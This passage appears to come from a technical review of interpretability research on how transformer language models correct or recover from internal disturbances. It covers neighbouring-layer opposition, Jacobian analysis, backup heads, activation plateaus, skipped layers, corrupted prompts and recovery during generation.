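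At a cosine of −0.2, only 4% of the squared length of a layer's contribution lies along the direction of the previous one, but this is far more than chance would produce. When Patrawala and colleagues compared neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B on different tokens, the average cosine was −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. They count a cosine below −0.1 as a correction, which is about three standard deviations below that average. The comparison also shows that the opposition is specific to each token, because layers that wrote fixed vectors against each other would oppose each other on different tokens too.

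Layers that steadily approached a target would instead all push in the same direction. The four invented layers that each halve the distance to 1, for example, contribute 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. Neighbours would oppose each other if each layer overshot. If each layer moved the state by one and a half times the remaining distance, the state would go from 0 to 1.5, then to 0.75, then to 1.125. But neighbours would also oppose each other if one layer wrote something of temporary use and the next erased it, and a negative cosine can't distinguish these cases.

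*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports a related pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, based on the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the residual stream it was added to. Over ten maths problems, the similarity was mostly positive in the earliest layers, then tended to be negative for the rest of the first half, where layers partly cancelled what was in the stream. This changed sharply around the middle, and later layers strengthened what was already there.

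They also applied the final normalization and unembedding to the stream at each depth, a method called the logit lens, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions began to approach the final output at about the same point, so much of the opposition comes before then. This makes it less likely that the layers are correcting an answer, although they could be correcting information that the answer will depend on.

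Csordás and colleagues note that the cosine also misses new content if a layer writes it while erasing old content. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) showed that cosine similarity is a poor guide to how much removing a layer reduces performance. A strongly negative cosine therefore doesn't show that the correction matters much to the output.

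### How training and context affect the opposition

The opposition is learned during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through this stage. It began to appear in the middle layers by 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, then grew stronger and spread to more layers. Two OLMo 2 models developed it in a similar way. The opposition therefore doesn't require later training on instructions or human preferences.

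Normalization is another possible cause. Most of these models normalize the stream before each attention layer and MLP layer reads it, which hides the stream's size from these components. They might write more than needed so that their output has an effect whatever the stream's size, and the next layer might then remove the excess. But layers still oppose each other in Gemma 2, which also normalizes each component's output and so should have a more predictable stream size. The same happens in OLMo 2, which normalizes only after each component. Patrawala and colleagues conclude that normalization can't be the whole explanation.

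Tokens with more text before them also tend to get more corrections, about one more for each additional 1,000 tokens of context across 2,000 long documents. In responses that Llama 3.1 8B wrote to 100 requests, newlines averaged 12.4 corrections out of a possible 31, the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6, and the marker that opens the text had none. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers correct each other more on tokens whose meaning depends on context, such as numbers, dates and punctuation.

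Their list of tokens is weaker evidence for this than it looks. "Jul" and "Today" are near the top, but each occurs 100 times and has the same number of corrections every time. They presumably come from a header that is identical in all 100 documents, so they provide little evidence about dates in varied text. The increase with context length doesn't have this problem.

Attention and MLPs both contribute to the correction, but the MLPs seem to contribute more. Their output opposes that of the previous layer's MLP and of earlier attention layers. Attention output also opposes earlier MLP output, but it tends to reinforce the output of other attention layers.

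### Changing the strength of a contribution

Two neighbouring layers could write in opposite directions because both respond to the same context, without either affecting the other. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's contribution by factors from 0 (removed) to 2 (doubled) before it reached the next layer. They measured the cosine between the original contribution and what the next layer wrote.

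In the layers where the opposition was active, it increased almost linearly with the factor by which the contribution was scaled. The next layer therefore responds directly to what the previous one wrote, much as the single units that Ahmad and colleagues tested responded to their doses. The opposition usually began to weaken when Patrawala and colleagues amplified the contribution to far more than double.

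Unlike most ablation studies, this experiment tests an excess as well as a loss. But a pure eraser would respond to both, so the case where the contribution is missing is more informative, because an eraser would then have nothing to oppose and its response would fall to zero. In some layers, mostly early ones, the cosine instead became positive, which means the next layer partly wrote what the missing contribution would have added.

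Suppose the next layer always writes 0.3 in some direction and also subtracts half of what it reads in that direction. The table shows what it writes when the previous layer contributes 1 in that direction.

| Factor | What the next layer reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.7 |

In an ordinary run, this invented layer opposes the contribution, as if the previous layer had written too much. After a removal, it replaces part of the contribution. Its behaviour changes sign at a factor of 0.6. A real layer might behave this way because it has its own access to the same information and removes some of the duplication, which would combine spare circuitry with erasure. The behaviour could be closer to error correction if the 0.3 depended on the context and brought the state towards a better answer.

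The experiment doesn't settle this, because it measured what the next layer wrote, not whether the final prediction improved. Removing a whole contribution can also put the model in an unusual state. Patrawala and colleagues warn that the support at a factor of 0 may come from self-repair mechanisms unrelated to the opposition in ordinary runs.

### Directions that a layer cancels or enlarges

A layer could weaken everything the previous one wrote, or it could remove some parts and keep others. Patrawala and colleagues used the layer's Jacobian to find out which. This is a matrix $J$ such that a small change $d$ in the layer's input changes the layer's contribution by approximately $Jd$.

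The idea is simplest in one direction, where the matrix reduces to a single number $e$. The disturbance $d$ stays in the residual stream, and the layer adds $e \cdot d$ to it:

$$d \;\to\; d + e\,d = (1+e)\,d.$$

With $e=-1$, nothing is left of the disturbance. With $e=0$ it passes through unchanged, and with $e=0.5$ it grows by half.

A real layer has thousands of directions and can turn a disturbance in one direction into a change in another. Patrawala and colleagues therefore averaged the matrix with its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged):

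$$\bar J = \tfrac{1}{2}(J + J^{\top}).$$

This keeps the part of the response that points along the disturbance or against it. The matrix $\bar J$ has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, each with a number $e$, called its eigenvalue.

The researchers examined 50 cases in Llama 3.1 8B where a layer opposed the previous one. In each case, they took the 50 eigenvectors along which the previous layer had written most. The eigenvalues formed two clusters, one near −1 and one near 0.5. In 50 cases without opposition, the eigenvalues had a single peak near 0. The opposing layers therefore cancelled the previous layer's contribution in some directions and enlarged it in others, which explains how the overall cosine can be only about −0.2.

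Patrawala and colleagues take the cluster near −1 to mean that the next layer completely reverses some features. This slightly overstates the result, because averaging the matrix with its transpose discards any response at right angles to the disturbance. A layer could cancel a signal in one direction while writing a related signal in another, where later layers could still read it. The 50 chosen directions also cover only a little over 15% of the squared length of the previous layer's contribution.

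A layer can cancel a disturbance in some directions without making the whole state converge. Suppose a disturbance has size 1 in each of two directions, with eigenvalues of −1 and 0.5. The layer removes the first part and increases the second to 1.5. The disturbance's length grows from about 1.41 to 1.5, so two runs that differ by it end up further apart. If the next layer did the same, the distance would grow to 2.25. The whole state would converge at a steady rate only if the disturbance shrank in every direction.

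Fernando and Guitchounts also found both shrinking and growth in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged each layer's Jacobian over 1,000 passages and included the disturbance that passes through unchanged, so an eigenvalue above 1 in size means growth. In layers 5 to 19, between 17% and 30% of the eigenvalues exceeded 1. About 98% of all eigenvalues came in pairs that represent rotation as well as growth or shrinking. Patrawala and colleagues left out this rotation. However, Fernando and Guitchounts gave each layer only the last token, so its attention heads couldn't respond to the rest of the text.

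We also can't tell from an eigenvalue of −1 what value the layer restores. A layer would have this eigenvalue whether it always set the state in that direction to zero or set it to the right answer. The network could still approach a target if the cancelled directions carried errors and the enlarged ones carried information that supported the answer. To find out, researchers would have to identify what the directions represent.

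### The propose-and-reject hypothesis

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the cancelled directions do carry something like errors. In their propose-and-reject hypothesis, one layer writes several candidate features, and the next uses the context to remove those that don't fit. Their example is the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202". One layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million". The next layer can attend to the earlier digits, so it keeps "million" and removes the other two.

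This would explain why both attention layers and MLPs take part, why corrections become more common as the context gets longer, and why a layer cancels only some of what the previous one wrote. But Patrawala and colleagues say they didn't test the hypothesis. The same observations could arise if a layer wrote information needed only by the next layer, which then erased it to free up room. They find this quick erasure puzzling, since it prevents any later layer from using the information.

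One possible test is to change the number to "808,202". If the hypothesis is right, the next layer should keep "thousand" and cancel "million". If it cancels the same features regardless of the earlier digits, it is probably clearing temporary information.

Even a positive result would concern only part of the definition of an optimizing system. A network can filter out unsuitable candidates in ordinary runs and still fail to recover from a disturbance that removes the right one. Propose-and-reject may be closer to the search-based definition by Hubinger and colleagues, because it involves several options and eliminates some of them. But that definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and a fixed rule that removes "thousand" after certain digits may not contain one.

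### Iterative inference as an explanation of self-repair

The iterative inference hypothesis is a broader explanation of why later components might fill gaps. As Rushing and Nanda describe it, a later head performs a task if no earlier head has left a signal that the task is done, so self-repair is a side effect of how the model normally works.

They found some support for the idea in what they call self-repressing heads. They saved a head's output, ran the model again with that output added to the stream the head reads, and measured how the head's direct effect changed. The direct effect of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium fell, and fell further when they added three or five times the output. They infer that the output may include a signal that the task no longer needs doing.

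In a normal forward pass, a head never reads its own output, so this ability would be useful only if earlier heads wrote similar signals. The head might also write less simply because the cues it relies on have become weaker. GPT-2 normalizes the stream before a head reads it, so adding a large vector makes everything else in the stream relatively smaller. Some heads are self-reinforcing, meaning they write more when their own output is already there, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a head that stops once a task is done. Rushing and Nanda report that some heads do both.

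Further support comes from Rushing and Nanda's experiment on the name task in GPT-2 Small. They gave the backup heads in later layers the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to copy names. Evidently the backups respond to a cue that is present before the name movers act, and something written to the stream in between normally suppresses them.

This experiment has the same effect as zeroing every attention head and MLP layer between the two groups, so it doesn't show which of them suppresses the backups. The name movers are a plausible source, because McDougall and colleagues found that their output makes backup heads attend less to names. The part of this output that directly predicts the name has little effect on most backups, which fits better with a signal that the task is done than with a measurement of the remaining error. A head that relied on such a signal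 could replace a missing head but wouldn't necessarily correct one that had copied the wrong name.

Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against the hypothesis. They point to induction and previous-token heads, which seem to lack substitutes, and to complex circuits in which heads in different layers have different functions. For example, some heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. These heads have to act before the name movers, so a later head can't simply make up for their missing output. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks are too basic, too complex or too resource-intensive for many heads to perform in turn.

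Predictions in ordinary runs don't always improve gradually either. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the logit lens to follow how four models answered multiple-choice questions. They looked for the layer where the model's eventual choice rose most in the ranking. The table gives results for three of the models on 100 common-sense questions, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

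| Model | Layer of largest change | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Accuracy was close to chance before the layer with the largest change and then jumped. This pattern matters more than the existence of such a layer, since every model has one. In Qwen, almost all the improvement came at once, while Llama and Granite kept improving afterwards. The logit lens may miss an answer that early layers represent in a different form, so the decision could begin earlier than it appears to. Even so, the results fit poorly with the idea that every layer improves the answer a little.

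*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) compared pairs of nearly identical prompts and found that the middle layers of some models temporarily favour the wrong answer, which late layers then correct. Deng checked this in 17 models by transplanting activations from one run into another. This correction resembles a return to the right answer more than the opposition between neighbouring layers does, because it has a known direction and spans many layers. But the model produces the error itself, in the same way each time, and late layers that have learned to reverse that error may not be able to correct an unfamiliar one.

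### Backup heads without opposing neighbours

GPT-2 is a counterexample to the idea that opposition between neighbouring layers is the general cause of self-repair. Its layers don't systematically oppose their neighbours, yet Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads in GPT-2 Small, and Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium.

GPT-2 still has some erasure between neighbouring layers. For example, head 10.7 suppresses names that the name movers in layer 9 have just copied. The cosine between neighbouring layers can easily hide opposition between a few heads on particular tokens, because it combines the outputs of all the heads and MLPs in each layer and averages over many kinds of text. The opposition in GPT-2 isn't strong and widespread enough to show up in whole layers.

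The two phenomena may also differ in their relation to dropout. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain why GPT-2 and Phi don't show the opposition, since Phi-3 has dropout in places similar to GPT-2's. Researchers also suspected early on that dropout caused backup heads. If both suggestions are right, dropout encourages self-repair and discourages the opposition between layers. But two model families are too few to establish this, and self-repair also occurs in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout.

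Opposition between neighbouring layers could still contribute to self-repair in models that have both. The opposition is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, but the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured occurs mainly in later layers, so any overlap is probably partial. Researchers could measure the overlap by ablating heads throughout Llama 3.1 8B while holding the next layer's contribution at its value from the intact run. If much of the repair disappeared in the layers with strong opposition but not in the others, the same coupling would probably be responsible for both the opposition and the repair.

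## Recovery from noise, skipped layers and corrupted inputs

Flint measures a system's robustness by the number of dimensions along which it can be disturbed and the size of the disturbance it can withstand. Removing a head or reversing a neuron's signal tests only a few dimensions. Random noise, a missing layer and a garbled prompt test many more, and language models often give the same answer under each of them. However, the answer can stay the same without the network having recovered from anything.

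### Ignored, shrinking and persisting disturbances

Suppose researchers add a vector of length 1 to the residual stream halfway through a forward pass, and the model still answers "Rome". Perhaps no later component uses the vector's direction, so it stays in the stream without affecting the output. Later layers may have cancelled most of it. Or it may have reached the output at full strength and lowered the probability of "Rome", but left it the most likely token.

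| What happens to the disturbance | Distance between disturbed and intact streams at the end | Change in the probabilities | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reads it | 1 | none | same |
| It shrinks | 0.1 | slight | same |
| It persists | 1 | clear | same |

Checking the top token can't tell these cases apart. To find out whether a disturbance shrinks, researchers have to measure the distance between the two streams after each layer. To find out whether it affects the output, they can compare all the probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

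$$D = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ in the intact run and $q_t$ its probability in the disturbed one. The divergence is zero only if the two runs agree on every token. If "Rome" falls from 60% to 45%, "Paris" rises from 30% to 40% and a third token rises from 10% to 15%, the divergence is about 0.05, although the top token is still "Rome".

The distance between the streams can be misleading because the stream gets longer with depth, as Csordás and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 70B. A disturbance of length 1 is 10% of a stream of length 10, but only 1% once the stream has grown to 100. After the final normalization, the disturbance therefore has less effect on the logits, even though no layer has removed any of it. Only a fall in the absolute distance shows that later layers removed part of the disturbance, and they may have done so without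 restoring an answer.

### Plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated GPT-2 Small's residual stream in random directions at the last token after the first layer, without changing its length. The KL divergence barely rose until the angle reached about 40°, when the vector had moved by 68% of its own length, so the model tolerates quite large disturbances of this kind. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately.

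They call the flat stretch around a real vector an activation plateau. They also warn that the explanation may be trivial, because GPT-2 may simply behave strangely when it receives vectors unlike those it normally produces. A second finding was that rotating towards another text's vector changes the output sooner than rotating in a random direction. This finding has held up less well. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) built a better set of random directions for comparison, and Heimersheim now thinks the original baseline may explain much of the difference.

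Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the stream gradually from one prompt's vector $A$ to another's vector $B$:

$$A + \alpha(B-A), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output stayed close to the one for $A$ until about halfway, then jumped and stayed close to the one for $B$. For two similar prompts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion to $\alpha$. In tests with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, and untrained models showed almost none.

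To produce a plateau, something in the network must respond weakly to small movements of the stream and strongly to larger ones. If the later layers were linear, moving the stream 20% of the way from $A$ to $B$ would also move the final state 20% of the way, however much those layers shrank the whole distance. The erasers and halving layers in the invented examples are linear, so neither would produce a plateau.

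Slightly different contexts often call for the same prediction, and a model that handles them well must respond only weakly to the differences between them. Any model that generalizes could therefore have plateaus, even without a mechanism for correcting errors.

### How plateaus form

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the source of the effect in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They moved the last token's vector from its value on one prompt to its value on another and recorded the state after every later layer. The plateaus became flatter and the jump sharper with each additional layer. This also held when they started at different depths, although early layers sharpened the jump more than late ones. If a pass returns to a target, recovery should improve with the number of remaining layers. These results fit that prediction better than the ablation results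 do.

The effect depends on the MLP layers. The plateaus disappeared when Shinkle and Heimersheim froze all the MLP outputs at their averages over the steps between the two prompts, but freezing the attention outputs changed little. The plateaus were almost the same in the version of GPT-2 Large that Baroni and colleagues made by removing the normalization divisor, so they don't depend on the divisor, which accounts for part of self-repair.

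However, the curves show relative distance, meaning the distance to one prompt's state divided by the sum of the distances to both. Suppose two states start 10 apart and later layers drive them 1,000 apart. If a disturbed state on the line between them starts 2 away from the first and stays 2 away, its relative distance still falls from 20% to 0.2%. It appears to be on a plateau even though it hasn't moved closer. The layers may be pulling disturbed states back, or they may only be pushing different answers apart.

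Measurements of very small disturbances give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) tracked the most sensitive direction at each layer of two small Pythia models, and how much a whole pass stretches a disturbance beyond the growth of the stream itself. Training made individual layers more sensitive, but the directions that one layer stretched most lined up less with those of the next, so a whole pass stretched disturbances only moderately. Disturbances in most other directions could still shrink. Fernando and Guitchounts found that only about seven directions effectively survive in Llama 3.1 8B, but their measurement compares directions with one another, so it can't show whether the others shrank or the seven outgrew them.

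### Whether the stream moves back

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of movement in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They inserted artificial vectors into the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Some had the same average and covariance as real vectors, while others mixed the entries of many real ones. Real vectors generally get longer from layer to layer, but these artificial ones got shorter at many layers. To shorten a vector, a layer has to add something that points partly against it, so the network doesn't just pass these disturbances along unchanged.

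After more layers, the artificial vectors began to grow at about the same rate as real ones. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the network moves the artificial vectors towards regions that real text occupies. They compare this to a dead trout, whose body can swim upstream in turbulent water without any control.

This could count as a return to a target, but the target would be very broad, because a state can come to resemble those of real text without recovering the answer that its own context calls for. In many of these experiments, the researchers had also removed all of the context except the start marker, so there was no particular answer to recover. The 2025 experiment by Fernando and Guitchounts did have an original path for comparison, and states returned close to it after being moved in the middle layers. But the experiment followed a single prompt, and the plots show only two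 of 4,096 dimensions, so states that look close may differ in the others.

Finlayson and colleagues also found that real vectors lie in distinct basins, separated by regions where a small movement makes a large difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, English, Chinese and Greek text occupy different basins. The researchers used this to make the model switch from English to Chinese, by choosing for each token the push that would land the vector in the middle of the next basin. On web text, the model then wrote a non-Chinese character 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed push. This modest gain suggests that the basins affect behaviour. The basins also limit recovery, because a vector that crosses into another basin stays there.

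How far a vector can move before the output changes depends on the direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared random directions with ones that carry a meaning, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They rotated the stream at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the state near the end moved. They then combined pairs of directions. Let $x$ and $y$ be the sizes of the two parts of a disturbance, each divided by the size that would leave the plateau on its own. The edge of the plateau fits

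$$x^p + y^p = 1.$$

If only a disturbance's overall size matters, $p$ is 2. It averaged 2.03 for random directions and 2.42 for meaningful ones. The averages for meaningful directions were also above 2 in five other models. With $p=2.42$, an even mixture of two directions has to be about 6% larger than a disturbance along one of them before it leaves the plateau.

The difference is small, but it is in the direction that one theory predicts. In superposition, features that share directions interfere with one another, so a network has to suppress weak signals scattered over many features while letting through strong signals in a few. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say that plateaus could also have other causes, such as a general pull towards the states that real text produces. Even if the theory is right, this kind of error correction would remove noise without checking whether the answer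 is correct, so a strong, well-formed signal for "Paris" would pass through even in a prompt about the Colosseum.

### Missing and swapped layers

Skipping a layer removes everything its attention heads and MLP would have added. Belrose and colleagues found that skipping any layer except the first barely increased prediction error, much as Veit and colleagues had found in image classifiers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, skipped each layer in turn in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They tested the models on a million tokens of The Pile.

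The damaged models kept 72% to 95% of the original predictions, and models with more layers were more robust. Skipping or swapping the first layer was disastrous, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Lad and colleagues see the first layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, so every later layer depends on it. Under Flint's definition, losing the first layer puts the state outside the basin.

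Swapping middle layers did less harm than skipping them. If each layer had to correct the one before, we might expect the order to matter more. But these models may not be the best test of that idea, since GPT-2 doesn't show the opposition between neighbouring layers that Llama 3 does.

Most of the evidence concerns the model's output, so it can't show whether later layers compensated. Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to the many paths around each layer, which would keep working even if no later layer responded to the damage. Csordás and colleagues measured how later layers respond in Llama 3.1 70B. They found layers that matter a lot to the prediction but have little influence on what later layers write, so later layers evidently don't make up for such a layer when it is missing.

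Longer answers are also less robust than single predictions. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time from Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Scores on summarization stayed fairly stable, but removing certain layers caused sharp drops on maths and coding problems. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that scores based on the probability of a given text depend mostly on early layers, while reasoning and generation need the middle and late ones.

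These results are compatible with the high agreement on single tokens. If a solution takes 200 tokens and each has a 1% chance of a mistake that makes the answer wrong, only 13% of solutions will avoid one. A disturbance that leaves 99% of top tokens unchanged can therefore make most answers wrong.

The damage also depends on which layers are skipped. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The model kept 94% of its score on maths problems when the selection avoided consecutive layers, but 40% when it allowed them. The layers between the gaps might repair some of the damage, or neighbouring layers might do similar work, so that skipping several in a row also removes the layers that could have compensated.

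### Corrupted prompts

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck damaged the input text and left the network intact. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science, common-sense and reading-comprehension questions. They deleted words, replaced them with words such as "the" and "of", scrambled the letters within them, or inserted irrelevant sentences. The damage affected between 10% and 100% of the text they could change. With half of it deleted, one question read "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" Its four answer choices, including the correct one, "dry palms", were left intact.

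Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deleting and replacing words reduced it the most, and adding irrelevant sentences reduced it the least. Questions about a passage were the most sensitive to the damage.

Garg and Beck also trained two small models, with 4 and 10 layers of attention and no MLPs, to continue sequences of numbers such as 12787, 12757, 12727. The training sequences were all undamaged, but the training used dropout, which could itself have made the models somewhat tolerant of damage. They then replaced some numbers with zeros, with other numbers from within the sequence's range, or with numbers from outside it. They never changed the last number before the prediction.

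To test whether particular heads were responsible for the recovery, they made 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer of the larger model attend equally to every token up to the current one. They did this separately for each of the ten layers and averaged the results. The table gives the accuracy with the numbers replaced by zeros.

| Numbers replaced | No heads altered | 4 heads | 6 heads | 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
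| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Altering the heads in one layer at a time made little difference. At 10% corruption, accuracy averaged 95.3% across the ten layers. If altering any one layer's heads had reduced accuracy to zero, the average could have been at most 90%, so the model could do without any one layer's selective attention. The average could still hide a layer that mattered more than the others. The experiment doesn't show whether the model could do without several layers' attention at once, or whether other layers compensated.

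### A return or ordinary inference

Garg and Beck traced the process by running the damaged sequence and restoring values from the undamaged run at some positions, one layer at a time. At the first layer of the 10-layer model, restoring a damaged position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring undamaged positions had the larger effect, and near the end almost all the effect came from restoring the final position. The larger models followed a similar pattern.

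This pattern can occur without any repair. Useful information has to reach the last position in every pass, whether or not the text is damaged. Once it has moved there, restoring the position it came from no longer helps.

If the state returned to a target, it should first move away from the undamaged run and then come back. In the 10-layer model, the cosine between the damaged and undamaged states at the final position stayed at about 0.95 throughout the runs that gave the right answer. In the runs that failed, it fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. The successful runs therefore look more like cases where the damage barely moved the state than cases where the model repaired it.

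Failures did involve something like the edge of a basin. Garg and Beck gradually moved the final position's state from its undamaged value to its damaged one and compared the change in the logit with a straight-line prediction. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was close for both successes and failures. At the full distance, the error was about eight times as large for failures, as we would expect if the failed states had crossed one of the sharp boundaries between plateaus.

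After Garg and Beck further trained the 10-layer model on sequences in which zeros replaced half the numbers, its accuracy fell to 50% at 90% damage rather than at 40%. Its accuracy on undamaged sequences hardly changed after this training, but training with 90% damage reduced it to 60%.

In the large models, a simple classifier could tell damaged from undamaged science questions almost perfectly from the residual stream at the final position, at both the first and last layers. So the network doesn't remove every sign of the damage, although the classifier's accuracy doesn't show how large the remaining difference is or whether it affects the answer.

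A more basic reason to doubt that this is recovery in Flint's sense is that the damaged text is the starting point of the pass, so nothing disturbs the pass after it begins. Reaching the same answer from many starting points isn't enough, because any function that gives one output for many inputs does that. A program that checks whether a number is even returns "yes" for half of all whole numbers without steering towards that answer.

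Ordinary inference explains the number sequences well. In 12787, 12757, 0, 12697, the remaining numbers are enough to show that the sequence falls by 30 at each step. The model can subtract 30 from the last number without working out what the zero replaced. In the multiple-choice tasks, the answer choices contain some of the missing information, and a random guess is right 20% or 25% of the time.

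### Recovery over later tokens

A language model runs a new forward pass for every token it writes, and each pass can read the text so far, which creates a feedback loop that a single pass lacks. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed the internal states of several models towards an irrelevant topic throughout their answers. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with words like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. This happened at a rate of 3.8%, and less often in smaller models.

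The researchers identified 26 internal features that seemed to be involved. Disabling them reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. This behaviour resembles the feedback that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described, because the model's output becomes part of the input that guides its next steps. But each pass starts with the push still in place, so the model recovers over the course of writing, which doesn't show that any single pass can undo a disturbance.

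The same loop can also make a disturbance last. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and moved only the state of the first response token into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the states of the following tokens tended to lie in that basin too.
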